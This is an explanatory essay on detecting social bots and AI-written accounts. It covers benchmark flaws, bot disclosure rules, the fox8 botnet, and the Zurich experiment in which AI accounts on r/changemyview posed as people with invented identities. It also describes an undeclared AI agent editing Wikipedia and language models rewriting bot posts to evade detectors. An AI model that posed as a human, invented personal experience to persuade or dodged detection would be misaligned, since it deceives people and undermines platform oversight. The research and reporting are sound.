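The same few questions did not work on every dataset, as they should have if bots really were this easy to recognise. The questions usually reflected how researchers had built the dataset. In the honeypot data, for example, the account's creation date was important because few of the spammers had joined Twitter more than a month before the honeypots started. A detector that relied on that date would treat most people who joined Twitter later as bots.

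On TwiBot-20, the single question was whether Twitter had verified the account, and unverified accounts were classed as bots. The labelling rules guaranteed that no verified account was a bot, so the only possible errors were unverified people classed as bots. Hays and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 80%, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of people classified correctly. Since the rule classifies every bot correctly, it must have done the same for about 60% of the people, which means that about 60% of the people in the test were verified. Very few Twitter users were verified, but the TwiBot-20 researchers had started from famous accounts, which tend to follow one another. The rule was as accurate as the best detector in the original TwiBot-20 paper, but among ordinary users it would label almost everybody a bot.

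The forests in the last column used only four counts, such as followers and tweets, because most of the datasets shared few other features. The forest trained without TwiBot-20 was 80% accurate on held-back accounts from the other benchmarks but 52% accurate on TwiBot-20. About 56% of TwiBot-20's labelled accounts are bots, so labelling every account a bot would have been slightly more accurate. The forests did best on the two cresci datasets, which contain some of the same fake followers. Hays and colleagues attribute the better results to shared accounts or similar collection methods.

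Some developers, including Botometer's, had tried to improve detection by training a separate classifier for each type of bot, such as spammers or fake followers. This works best if datasets of the same type of bot resemble each other. Hays and colleagues found that they could identify which of two datasets a fake follower came from with 97% accuracy by asking a single question. A classifier trained on one seller's fake followers could therefore easily miss another's.

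### How an earthquake became a sign of being human

Asking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to score 98% on cresci-2017. Cresci and colleagues had described the dataset's human accounts as a random sample of people who had answered a simple question. Hays and colleagues looked at some of these accounts and found that they had tweeted about an earthquake, and that an automated account had then asked them for more information.

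The questions came from a project on disaster relief. *Towards better social crisis data with HERMES* (Avvenuti, Bellomo and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the system. When the US Geological Survey reports an earthquake, a program collects tweets that contain certain keywords and picks out likely witnesses. Bots then ask them about damage or their location, and the program collects the replies.

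Anyone who answers such a question sensibly is very probably a person, so the project had produced a few thousand reliable human labels. Cresci and colleagues combined these accounts with bots they had found through an election in Rome, an app's hashtag, links to Amazon and the purchase of fake followers, and those bots had little reason to mention earthquakes.

A learning algorithm that can use the words in tweets will select whichever word best separates humans from bots. In this dataset "earthquake" does so almost perfectly, and the resulting rule labels an account human if it has tweeted the word and a bot if it hasn't.

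The usual checks would miss this problem. A random split puts earthquake tweeters in both the training and test data, so the rule works on the test data too. Rereading the accounts to check their labels doesn't help, because every label may be correct.

The rule fails on other users. Suppose a population contains 9,000 people, of whom 2% have ever tweeted "earthquake", and 1,000 bots that never have. The rule flags all the bots and 8,820 people, so its precision is about 10%. It would also miss a bot that posts earthquake warnings.

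A complex detector could rely on the same signal without anyone noticing. The best published result on cresci-2017 came from a neural network that took tweets as input and was almost 100% accurate. The high score of a one-word rule shows that the network could have scored nearly as well without learning anything about automation, though it doesn't prove that the network relied on that word.

### The reply

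Cresci and colleagues answered both Hays and colleagues and Gallwitz and Kreil in one article. They argue that the bots in a botnet inevitably share quirks, so any dataset of known botnets will contain some, and the researchers who collected the data are mostly not at fault.

This explains why Echeverría and colleagues' classifier needed so few examples of some botnets, but not the two most striking results in the Hays study. The earthquake signal came from the human accounts, which had no common operator, and the verification signal came from a labelling rule. Researchers created both signals through how they collected and labelled accounts, and could have avoided them.

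Cresci and colleagues' strongest argument is that nobody can assemble an unbiased and comprehensive dataset of bots, because that would require a random sample of all existing bots, including those in undiscovered botnets, which their operators work to keep hidden. A platform could give researchers a random sample of its accounts, but it could not tell them which accounts were undetected bots. Schutzman's hope that better platform data would give researchers a complete picture of bots therefore seems too optimistic. Platform data could, however, have provided a proper sample of users in which to count false positives.

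Cresci and colleagues also object that Hays and colleagues compared trivial classifiers with general-purpose detectors on the data the trivial ones were trained for. They add that the trivial classifiers used features, such as verification, that had helped determine the labels. That would be an unfair way to choose a detector, but Hays and colleagues say explicitly that they don't recommend their simple rules for detecting bots. They used the rules, including the one based on verification, to show that a benchmark's labels can leak into its features.

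Other researchers had reported poor generalisation before Hays and colleagues did. Chao Yang's group showed in 2013 that older detectors missed newer spammers, and Echeverría and colleagues reported the problem in their leave-one-botnet-out study, five years before Hays and colleagues. Hays and colleagues cite that study and say that they build on it. They added an explanation, tracing particular high scores to particular decisions about how data was collected and labelled.

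Finally, Cresci and colleagues object, as they did to Gallwitz and Kreil, that the study tested only supervised detectors. It therefore gives no evidence about methods that look for groups. On other benchmarks, one such method, Digital DNA, was only 48% accurate (TwiBot-20, in Feng and colleagues' test) and 40% accurate (cresci-2017). Its developers had designed it for preselected groups, such as one candidate's retweeters, so a benchmark that mixes many kinds of accounts is an unfavourable test. DeBot and other methods based on synchronisation may misclassify legitimate coordinated activity. Reubold and colleagues cite a study in which a detector of coordinated campaigns misclassified 46% of such activity.

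The Hays study shows that a high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a detector works elsewhere. It doesn't measure how any detector performs on Twitter as a whole, and the reply explains why outsiders could never fully measure that. Cresci and colleagues themselves recommend testing detectors on bots with different characteristics, using only information that would be available in practice.

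### The end of free access to Twitter data

Better benchmarks would have required new data, but in 2023 Twitter (renamed X that year) ended free access to its programming interface. *Social Bots*, a handbook chapter that Botometer's developers completed at the end of that year, reports that many research projects stopped or were suspended as a result. Detectors had always depended on the platform's decisions. In 2019, for instance, Twitter stopped disclosing whether an account had location sharing switched on, which had been an important feature for detecting bots.

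Botometer could no longer work as it had, because it relied on downloading an account's recent tweets each time someone requested a score. In June 2024 its developer, Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), released Botometer X, an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023 (OSoMe's *botometer*). The archive has no scores for accounts created since then. Users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves (Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*). OSoMe's *Archived Projects* lists two related tools, BotSlayer and BotAmp, as unavailable.

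The change also made old datasets harder to use. To respect users' privacy or Twitter's rules, researchers often published only a list of account IDs, and others had to download the account data again. Hays and colleagues had already left out two such datasets because so much time had passed. New work still relies on older data. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) uses TwiBot-22, whose accounts predate the public release of ChatGPT, and cites the 2017 estimate that 9–15% of users were bots.

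The EU's Digital Services Act offers researchers another way to get data, though Botometer's developers called its practical value uncertain at the end of 2023. Article 40 requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public, and lets vetted researchers apply through a national regulator for data that isn't. The detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. Both kinds of access are only for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

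An outside researcher in 2026 can therefore use archived scores and old benchmarks, pay X for new data, or request data under the act. Non-public data obtained through such a request could be more useful than the free access that ended in 2023, because it might include a platform's own records of suspensions and logins. But a right to apply for data for one project does not replace a service that anyone could use to check an account within seconds.

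### What a test set for agent detectors would need

Tests of AI agent detectors could easily repeat the earthquake mistake. Suppose a shop tests a detector on 1,000 visits in March by agents that its engineers ran on rented servers, and 1,000 visits by customers from the previous December. Every label is correct, but the detector could score almost 100% by recognising the servers' network addresses, the browser version released in February, or the absence of Christmas shopping.

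To avoid this, testers would have to collect human and agent visits on the same site in the same weeks, with both groups doing similar tasks over similar connections. Paid volunteers could supply the human visits, but they might behave differently from customers spending their own money. The testers would therefore also need a sample of ordinary visitors to measure false positives, and a way to confirm that these visitors were people without relying on the signals the detector uses.

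The test should leave whole products out of the training data, as Echeverría and colleagues left out whole botnets. A detector trained on visits by five companies' agents would have to recognise a sixth company's, and then the new versions that all six release a few months later. Before trusting any score, the testers could use the same data to train a decision tree with only one or two questions. If the tree did nearly as well as the detector, they would need to find out why.

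Labels would need more than two values, because a person may search for a flight and then let an agent fill in the form. The test should also include people who use password managers or screen readers, since software performs some of their actions and a detector might misclassify them as agents.

Testers of agent detectors have one advantage over bot researchers, because they can subscribe to most commercial agents and run them as often as they like, so they know for certain which visits were automated. They can't do this with privately built agents meant to pass as human, so a detector's recall on those would remain unknown, as it does for hidden botnets.

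## Up to 2023: bots that declare themselves

Detectors exist because operators usually don't disclose that their accounts are automated. Wikipedia, Twitter and the state of California each tried to get them to do so. A truthful declaration can supply facts that are hard to infer from behaviour, such as who runs a bot and what it is for. Twitter also had a verified badge, but it concerned an account's identity rather than whether the account was automated.

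| Scheme | Who must declare | Who checks | What a declared account gains | What happens to a silent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's bot policy | Anyone whose software edits by itself | A volunteer committee, before the bot runs | Permission to run, with fewer technical limits | Any administrator may block it |
| Twitter's automation label, at its 2022 launch | Nobody | Nobody | Possibly more trust from readers | Nothing, unless it breaks other rules |
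| California's bot law | Operators who would otherwise deceive people to make a sale or sway a vote | Nobody in advance | Protection from liability under the law | Its operator may face legal action |
| Verified badge, before November 2022 | Nobody | Twitter | A mark that the account is genuine | It has no badge |
| Verified badge, since then | Nobody | X, but not against the old criteria | The same mark, as part of a paid subscription | It has no badge |

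### Wikipedia's bot approval

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, which covers the English edition, approval works as follows:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with a name ending in "Bot". Its user page must prominently identify the operator's own account.
2. The operator files a public request that describes the task precisely and shows that other editors want it done.
3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of technically skilled editors, usually authorises a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
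4. If the group approves the task, a user with special rights adds a "bot" flag to the account.

Approval covers only that task, and the operator remains responsible for repairing any damage. Administrators can block an unapproved bot on sight. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) reports that administrators can also temporarily block an approved bot that malfunctions or exceeds its task, and that the group can revoke approval if the operator ignores complaints.

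Wikipedia's bot flag lifts some technical limits and hides a bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes. Geiger (2011) notes in *The Lives of Bots* that editors therefore don't review them. In effect, Wikipedia checks the program once instead of checking every edit. This saves a lot of work, since Geiger estimates that bots make about 16% of edits to the English-language Wikipedia.

Registration also records a bot's purpose. In February 2013, Adam Shoreland asked for permission to have his bot, Addbot, remove links that a new central database had made redundant, and the group approved the request within two days. In March, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. In the edit data alone, this looks like the largest fight between bots ever recorded. Geiger and Halfaker, responding to a widely reported study that had counted such reversals as conflict, found that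 the great majority were routine work.

A known operator also gives people someone to complain to. In late 2006, a bot called HagermanBot began signing comments that Wikipedia editors had left unsigned. Many editors objected, though they had accepted people occasionally doing the same thing. The dispute ended in a compromise that let editors opt out.

The operator's account doesn't have to carry a legal name. The administrator who ran AntiVandalBot, for example, went by Tawker. Wikipedia therefore ties a bot to somebody with a reputation on the site, though a court might not be able to find that person.

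The register is also incomplete. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) used four sources to identify bots, including an editor-maintained list of unflagged ones, but reports that it probably still missed some.

### Twitter's automation label

In March 2020 Twitter published rules asking developers to identify their well-meant bots as bots (Engadget, *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots*, 2020). In September 2021 it began testing a label that showed the word "Automated", a robot icon and a link to the operator's account. Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* (2021) describes the test, in which ten volunteer developers labelled 532 bots. One developer, Andrei Taraschuk, had made about 500 of these, which posted art. Twitter already knew all ten developers, so the test gave no evidence about whether strangers would declare their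 bots.

Twitter opened the label to all automated accounts in February 2022. According to Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it from audits*, the label was optional, so the operator of a harmful bot could leave it off, and Twitter did not audit operators who used it.

The label had modest benefits. Twitter's researchers expected readers to trust labelled bots more, and some developers were glad to stop people mistaking their bots for humans. Protection from mistaken deletion would have been a stronger incentive, because Twitter had once deleted all of Taraschuk's bots overnight. Gizmodo suggested that the label might prevent a repeat, but Twitter didn't promise that in its description of the test.

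X has since made its rules stricter on paper. Its developer rules now require every bot that uses the programming interface to display the label, name its operator and link to an account that a person manages. Yet X's *About automated account labels* still says that the label appears once an account accepts an invitation to a test group. The *Automation rules* (2026) prohibit automation that works through the website instead of the programming interface, so an AI agent that posts through a browser breaks the rules even if it declares itself.

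There is little evidence on how often undeclared bots get caught. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic et al., 2024) cites a 2018 paper that identified 849 accounts as bots in year-old Twitter data. Twitter had suspended only 153 of them (18%). Some of the 849 may have been people, in which case Twitter's record was better than this figure suggests.

### The verified badge

Twitter introduced the badge in 2009 to show that prominent accounts belonged to the people or organisations they named. Its staff checked that an account was "active, notable and authentic". A badge was therefore good evidence of identity and fairly good evidence that a person ran the account, which is why it worked so well as a shortcut in TwiBot-20.

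In November 2022 Twitter began selling the badge for about $8 a month without that check. Fortune (2022) reported that experts had warned this could lead to impersonation. Within days, accounts with paid badges were impersonating politicians, athletes and companies. One posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended sales and resumed them in December.

The badge looked the same before and after the change, so anyone who relied on its old meaning was easy to deceive. A detector that treated verified accounts as human would have had the same problem. X later added gold badges for organisations and grey ones for governments, and subscribers can have their identity documents checked. But an ordinary blue badge still shows only that the account has a subscription and meets X's eligibility requirements. The European Commission fined X in December 2025,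 partly because it found that the paid badge deceived users.

A fee makes it more expensive to run many accounts. In October 2023 X began testing a charge of $1 a year for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines who wanted to post, and also required them to verify a phone number. The charge adds $1,000 a year to the cost of running a thousand posting bots, but paying it doesn't show who runs them.

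### California's bot law

California's law took effect on 1 July 2019. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). Many cyborgs therefore fall outside it. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, an operator breaks the law only if all of these conditions hold:

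- the bot communicates or interacts online with a person in California;
- the operator intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication;
- the aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

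The third condition makes the law quite narrow. The bots that supported a candidate in Rome posed as people and were meant to win votes, but their retweets passed on what he had really said. In a Californian election, a prosecutor would have had to show that the operator meant to deceive voters about the content of the messages as well as about who was spreading them. A fake follower that never posts might not count as communicating with anyone.

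The law is also hard to enforce. It exempts the platforms and gives private individuals no right to sue, though Mondaq notes that regulators and plaintiffs might try to use California's general unfair competition law. Anyone bringing a case would first have to detect the bot, find its operator and prove intent.

A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have dropped the intent requirement and extended the duty to disclose beyond sales and elections. Amendments to the bill would have let the attorney general and local prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*). The committee's analysis mentions no case brought under the 2019 law, which suggests there had been few or none. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025 (LegiScan's *CA AB410*), while other laws introduced separate disclosure duties for AI systems.

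### Objections to compulsory labels

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that requiring all bots to disclose themselves, including those that deceive nobody, would violate the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. It reasoned that a person is speaking through a program that delivers prewritten answers, and that people also write the code behind more sophisticated chatbots.

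The Assembly committee had two main answers. One was that courts generally treat disclosure requirements more leniently than limits on what someone may say, and a bot that has disclosed itself can still say anything. The other was that words composed by a machine-learning model have a weaker connection to any person's own speech. The second answer is more convincing for AI agents than for older bots, whose operators usually wrote or chose the messages. The committee had raised free-speech concerns about the original law in 2018. It also accepted that some AI-written messages may reflect a person's views so closely that the person's rights are at stake.

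EFF also argued that a general duty would serve no significant public interest. The committee replied that people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human whenever they could reasonably be mistaken. It cited an estimate that bots account for half of internet activity to show the scale of the problem, though such figures mostly count crawlers.

A second group, Oakland Privacy, was concerned about anonymity. People use aliases online to avoid harassment or losing their jobs, and the group expects whistleblowers to eventually use bots too. One of the developers in Twitter's test had a similar worry about Editing the Gray Lady, a bot that tweets whenever The New York Times changes a headline. Its creator is anonymous, and linking the bot to a personal account could expose them to harassment.

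How serious this objection is depends on what the label reveals. AB 410 would have required a bot to disclose that it was a bot, but not who ran it. Wikipedia and Twitter link a bot to another account. That account can be pseudonymous, but it may contain enough information to identify its owner.

Enforcement could threaten anonymity even if the label itself doesn't. A person wrongly suspected of running an unlabelled bot might have to show an identity document to prove otherwise. If unlabelled bots were rare, most of the accounts a detector flagged could belong to people wrongly suspected in this way. Compulsory labelling therefore doesn't avoid the false positives of bot detection if a detector decides whom to investigate.

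The amendments limited AB 410 to bots that operate without human oversight and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. This limit would protect people who use software to help them write, but the operator of an undeclared bot could claim that somebody had reviewed its posts.

### Why approval worked on Wikipedia

Every edit to Wikipedia passes through the site's own software, so administrators can enforce its policy by blocking a bot's account. Wikipedia also keeps earlier versions of its pages, so editors can fairly easily undo what an unapproved bot has done.

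Approval also lets operators run their bots faster. Addbot undid more than 7,000 edits a day. An undeclared bot limited to 200 edits a day, to avoid looking automated, would have needed about two years to do the same job. Most operators also wanted to improve the encyclopedia, so they had little reason to hide.

Twitter had similar control over accounts and could delete posts, though only after people had read them. But it offered operators much less in return for declaring their bots. The two sites differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that incentives made the difference, but it suggests that control over a site is not enough to get operators to declare their bots.

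The conditions mostly don't hold on the open web. A shop can block an agent from its site, but the agent can go to another shop or return from a different network address. The shop can cancel a fraudulent order, but it can't get back personal data that an agent has copied. Declaring an agent may also get it blocked, as Perplexity could reasonably fear with Comet. Large sites could recreate some of Wikipedia's advantages by agreeing to recognise the same approvals and giving approved agents faster access.

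Even on Wikipedia, AI agents have weakened the incentive to declare. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent that wrote several articles in March 2026 while editing at about human pace. The agent said what it was on its user page only after editors recognised its text as AI-generated. Gizmodo reports that editors blocked it for running unapproved bot scripts. The agent later named its supposed operator, but the name could have been wrong, and Wikipedia's rules restrict revealing users' identities. Bot approval would have linked the agent to its operator's account before it made any edits.

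Later that month, editors reported a second suspected agent. It had not declared itself and was connecting through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. It was also blocked. Wikipedia could stop both accounts and undo their edits, but only after people noticed them. A guideline adopted the same month bars AI-generated text from articles, with narrow exceptions for help in editing a person's own writing (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). An operator whose agent writes articles therefore cannot get it approved, which is a good reason not to declare it.

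## 2023 to 2026: accounts written by language models

People who tried to talk to the Rome candidate's bots never got a reply, because the operator had no easy way to write one. Language models changed that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. These programs learn from large amounts of text and can then write about almost anything on request. A bot that uses one can word the same message differently each time and respond to what somebody has just said. If the operator describes an invented person to the model, the bot can also keep that person's age, job and opinions consistent from post to post.

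The Internet Research Agency reportedly needed hundreds of paid bloggers for this kind of work. Yang and Menczer point out in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) that by 2023 an operator could buy large volumes of text cheaply from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Language models made some of the signals that detectors relied on much less useful. In his review *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, Ferrara (2023) lists repetitive posts and telltale keywords among the early signals, and expects language-based methods to struggle with text from newer models. But a language model can't make an account older or give it real followers. Accounts with the same job also still have to do similar things, which group detectors look for.

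### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer found one of the first known botnets of this kind because its operator carelessly let the bots post ChatGPT's standard refusals, which often contained the words "as an AI language model". The researchers searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets containing it, posted by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023.

Most of these accounts probably weren't bots. Of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, 76 seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets, took their articles from real ones and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of the three. Yang and Menczer called these 1,140 accounts the fox8 botnet, after one of the sites.

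Individually, the accounts looked fairly ordinary. Most were over seven years old, and many posted selfies that the operator had stolen from other websites. On average they had 74 followers and 150 tweets, and only about 3% of an account's tweets linked to the three sites. With the midpoint of its scale as the cutoff, Botometer detected almost none of them. Its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT existed, but Yang and Menczer add that even human experts could not easily tell what these accounts were one at a time.

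The accounts looked much less ordinary as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation. Replies were about 12 times as likely between any two fox8 accounts as between any two other users of the phrase. The mix of original tweets, replies and retweets was also similar from bot to bot, whereas it varied widely among people. Yang and Menczer concluded that group methods could detect this botnet, though the same signals might not reveal others.

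The refusals give some idea of what the operator had asked for. Of 1,205 such tweets, 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful, and 12% were explanations that the model couldn't do a requested task, such as browsing Twitter. Harmful requests were the most likely to produce a refusal, so these figures don't show that most of the botnet's output was abusive.

The search looked for accounts that had posted the phrase, so all 1,140 had done so. It missed any fox8 account that never posted a refusal, and any botnet whose operator filtered out the phrase or used a model that didn't refuse. Yang and Menczer expected operators to do both. The study is good evidence that botnets with model-written posts existed by early 2023, but it provides almost no evidence of how many there were.

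### AI-text detectors and the question of prevalence

Yang and Menczer also tried programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's classifier looked more promising when they averaged its scores over each account's tweets. On the 1,140 bots and 1,140 people whose tweets predated ChatGPT, the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are). But if the scores followed a bell curve, the reported averages and spreads imply that this threshold caught about 97% of the bots and wrongly flagged about a third of the people. When they applied the threshold to 1,986 random accounts that tweeted in English in May 2023, it flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts, and only a few looked suspicious. Short tweets caused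 many of the errors, and both "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold.

These results can't show how common such bots were. With a recall of 97%, a false-positive rate of 34% would mean that about 11% of the random accounts were bots, and a rate of 41% would mean that none were. The inspection suggests that the share was low, and Yang and Menczer believed that bots using language models were still rare. But that was in May 2023, and the models and their use have changed too much since then for the result to be a guide to 2026.

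### Language models as detectors

Language models can also judge whether accounts are bots. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, gave three models written descriptions of accounts, including their profile figures, posts and connected accounts. Each model made five judgements based on different parts of this information, and the majority determined whether the account was classified as a bot.

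The models did much better after further training on 1,000 labelled accounts than with only 16 labelled examples in the prompt. After this training, ChatGPT was 90% accurate on TwiBot-20 and 77% accurate on TwiBot-22, where it raised the best F1 score from 0.726 to 0.792. Earlier detectors had needed about 8,000 labelled accounts for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22, so the main advantage of a language model may be that it needs far fewer labels.

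The scores are open to the objection Hays and colleagues raised the year before, because the training and test accounts came from the same benchmarks. All the accounts dated from 2022 or earlier, so the study tested language models mainly on bots that did not use such models. Feng and colleagues say they could not get newer data because X had closed its research access.

In a second experiment, the researchers had language models disguise the bots by rewriting their posts and changing whom they followed. The F1 score of one older detector, which used the network of connections, fell from 0.77 to 0.54. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.9% and 7.7% for two older detectors, but by 2.3% for the combined vote of the newly trained models. This comparison may make the new detectors look somewhat more robust than they are, because the disguises were not designed specifically to deceive them.

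More recent simulations have made detection harder. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a new simulated botnet called GraphMind. One graph-based detector was 61.9% accurate on it, compared with 80.5% and 72.7% on two earlier simulated botnets, though four other graph-based detectors reached 70.7% to 76.8% on GraphMind. A text-only detector from 2019 scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing, since half the accounts were bots. The botnet never ran on a real platform, so the test leaves out anything a platform could learn from logins, devices or user reports.

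### Whether people can tell

The people talking to model-written accounts might recognise them even if software can't do so reliably. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants pairs of conversations about the same Reddit post, one real and one written by a language model, with the same length and structure. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 66% of the time when the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 56% of the time when it was Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that users can run themselves.

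The models had only a simple instruction to write like Reddit users, and no personas. The most successful participants usually mentioned style, such as a lack of sarcasm or an overly formal tone, which an operator could try to correct with better instructions. Participants also knew that exactly one conversation in each pair was fake, information that forum readers don't have.

Interacting with suspected bots doesn't necessarily help people identify them. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), participants who could only read posts were 42% accurate and mistook about half of the bots' posts for human ones. Participants in an earlier experiment could interact with the bots and were also 42% accurate. The exact match may be a coincidence, because one experiment asked about posts and the other about users.

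People did better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* by Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), where 17 of them joined three-minute group chats in rooms of four and then named the participants they thought were human. They were 72% accurate overall. But the researchers used fairly small open models, whose messages stood out because they were more than three times as long as people's and contained about half as many spelling mistakes. Thirteen of the 17 people also had a background in computing, so they were not typical users.

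Practice may also help people recognize an AI. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a game in which they had to vote for the player they thought was an AI. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 50% higher on the second day than on the first. However, the pupils knew an AI was playing and could learn that particular AI's habits. Some of their messages also drew on information the AI didn't have, and strangers on a forum have much less of this to draw on than classmates do.

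Most of these experiments measured how well people picked out AI participants when they knew some were present. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, also surveyed people who had talked only to other people. They placed 221 students in nine online discussions, some of which included AI agents. Afterwards, 66% of the students who had talked with ordinary AI agents thought someone in their discussion was an AI, compared with 64% of those who had talked with agents given personas and 61% of those in discussions without any AI.

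With about 70 answers per group, differences this small could easily be due to chance, so a student's suspicion was almost useless as evidence. Taking part in a study may have made the students more suspicious than they would be elsewhere. Even so, the result gives platforms reason to be cautious about relying on user reports to find AI accounts.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written accounts on r/changemyview, a section of Reddit with 3.8 million users, without telling those users. People there post an opinion, invite arguments against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

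According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model ranked them, and one of the accounts posted the top-ranked one. In one version of the experiment, the models also received guesses about the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had made from that person's earlier posts. The Zurich researchers said they read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, so people still had some part in running these accounts.

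The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total as 1,783 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments, from 33 accounts, that remained in a public archive. In 43% of these, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience, and in 46% it referred to the identity of the person or group it was addressing. About two-thirds of the comments did at least one of these. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man".

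These inventions were useful because people on such a forum treat experience as evidence. Somebody who says they work at a domestic violence shelter gains authority, even though no reader can check the claim. A bot from 2015 could have copied such a biography, but it could not have used it to answer a particular stranger's argument.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them. According to the CMV Mod Team's post *META* (2025), the study's approved plan included this disclosure. The researchers' message arrived on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed their users on 26 April.

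The CMV Mod Team listed 13 of the experiment's 34 accounts as still active and said that Reddit had already removed the others for breaking its terms of service. Removing 21 of 34 is a recall of 62%, but nobody outside Reddit knows how it detected those accounts, or how many human users' accounts it removed by mistake in the same period. The 21 accounts may have behaved like ordinary spammers in ways unrelated to their writing.

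Yet Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. If so, it had detected most of the accounts without working out that they were connected or who ran them. An operator with worse intentions would not have written to the moderators, and could have replaced the 21 accounts.

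The moderators filed an ethics complaint. Among other things, they objected that the researchers had started using personalised arguments, instead of the ones their ethics commission had approved, without consulting it again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but stood by its approval of the study, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. The university at first told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the public reaction, and with Reddit considering legal action, it said the results would not be published.

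It therefore remains unclear how persuasive the accounts were. According to public reports, each earned between 6 and 12 deltas, but without a published comparison it is hard to say whether people writing a similar number of comments would have earned more or fewer.

### The argument about AI swarms

The Zurich accounts worked separately. Their 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so they hardly ever appeared together. Some researchers are more worried about "AI swarms", groups of AI-run accounts that work together towards one goal. Bouleimen and colleagues warn that swarms could make an opinion look widely shared or deepen political divisions. The argument depends on four claims:

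1. One operator can cheaply run many accounts with different personas.
2. The accounts write differently enough that nobody can link them by their text.
3. Readers take them for people.
4. Readers change their views, or what they are willing to say, when many apparent strangers agree.

The first claim is well supported. The fox8 operator ran more than a thousand accounts in 2023, and the Zurich team supplied 34 accounts with detailed, personalised arguments. The recognition experiments support the third claim, at least for short exchanges.

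The second is less certain. Chakraborty and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write comments for simulated Reddit discussions and measured how similar in meaning the comments in each discussion were. Higher numbers mean greater similarity.

| Comments written by | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 without personas | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 with a variety of personas | 0.46 |

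Giving the model different personas removed only about a quarter of the difference between its comments and people's, so a swarm that relied on one model might still be detectable as a group. But an operator could use several models, and on Moltbook, a network built for agents where many different models post, the average similarity was 0.32. Human comments can also be similar to each other, and they averaged 0.40 in the discussions without AI in the student experiment, where many participants wrote about Friendsgiving and football. A detector with a threshold just below the average for GPT-5.2 with personas could easily flag a group of students discussing the same holiday.

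The fourth claim has the least evidence. The Zurich experiment could not test it, because its accounts almost never agreed with one another in front of the same reader. In the student experiment, the human comments that followed those of the AI agents were more varied, with average similarity falling from 0.40 to about 0.30. A false consensus would be expected to make comments more similar, but these agents were keeping a friendly conversation going and had no opinion to promote.

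Swarms might also have little effect in practice. Jaidka and Ahmed mention influence campaigns that used language models to write comments and invent personas but drew little attention. The average fox8 account had 74 followers, about 14 of which were other fox8 accounts, so even a thousand such accounts could write excellent posts that hardly anyone outside the botnet read.

Jaidka and Ahmed reply that even modest effects matter when persuasion costs so little and an operator can repeat it on a large scale. How much they matter probably depends on where the swarm operates. On a network like Twitter, a new account first has to attract followers or get others to share its posts. On r/changemyview, the author of a post has asked strangers for arguments, so even a new account starts with an attentive reader.

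## 2025 to 2026: telling agents, people and impostors apart

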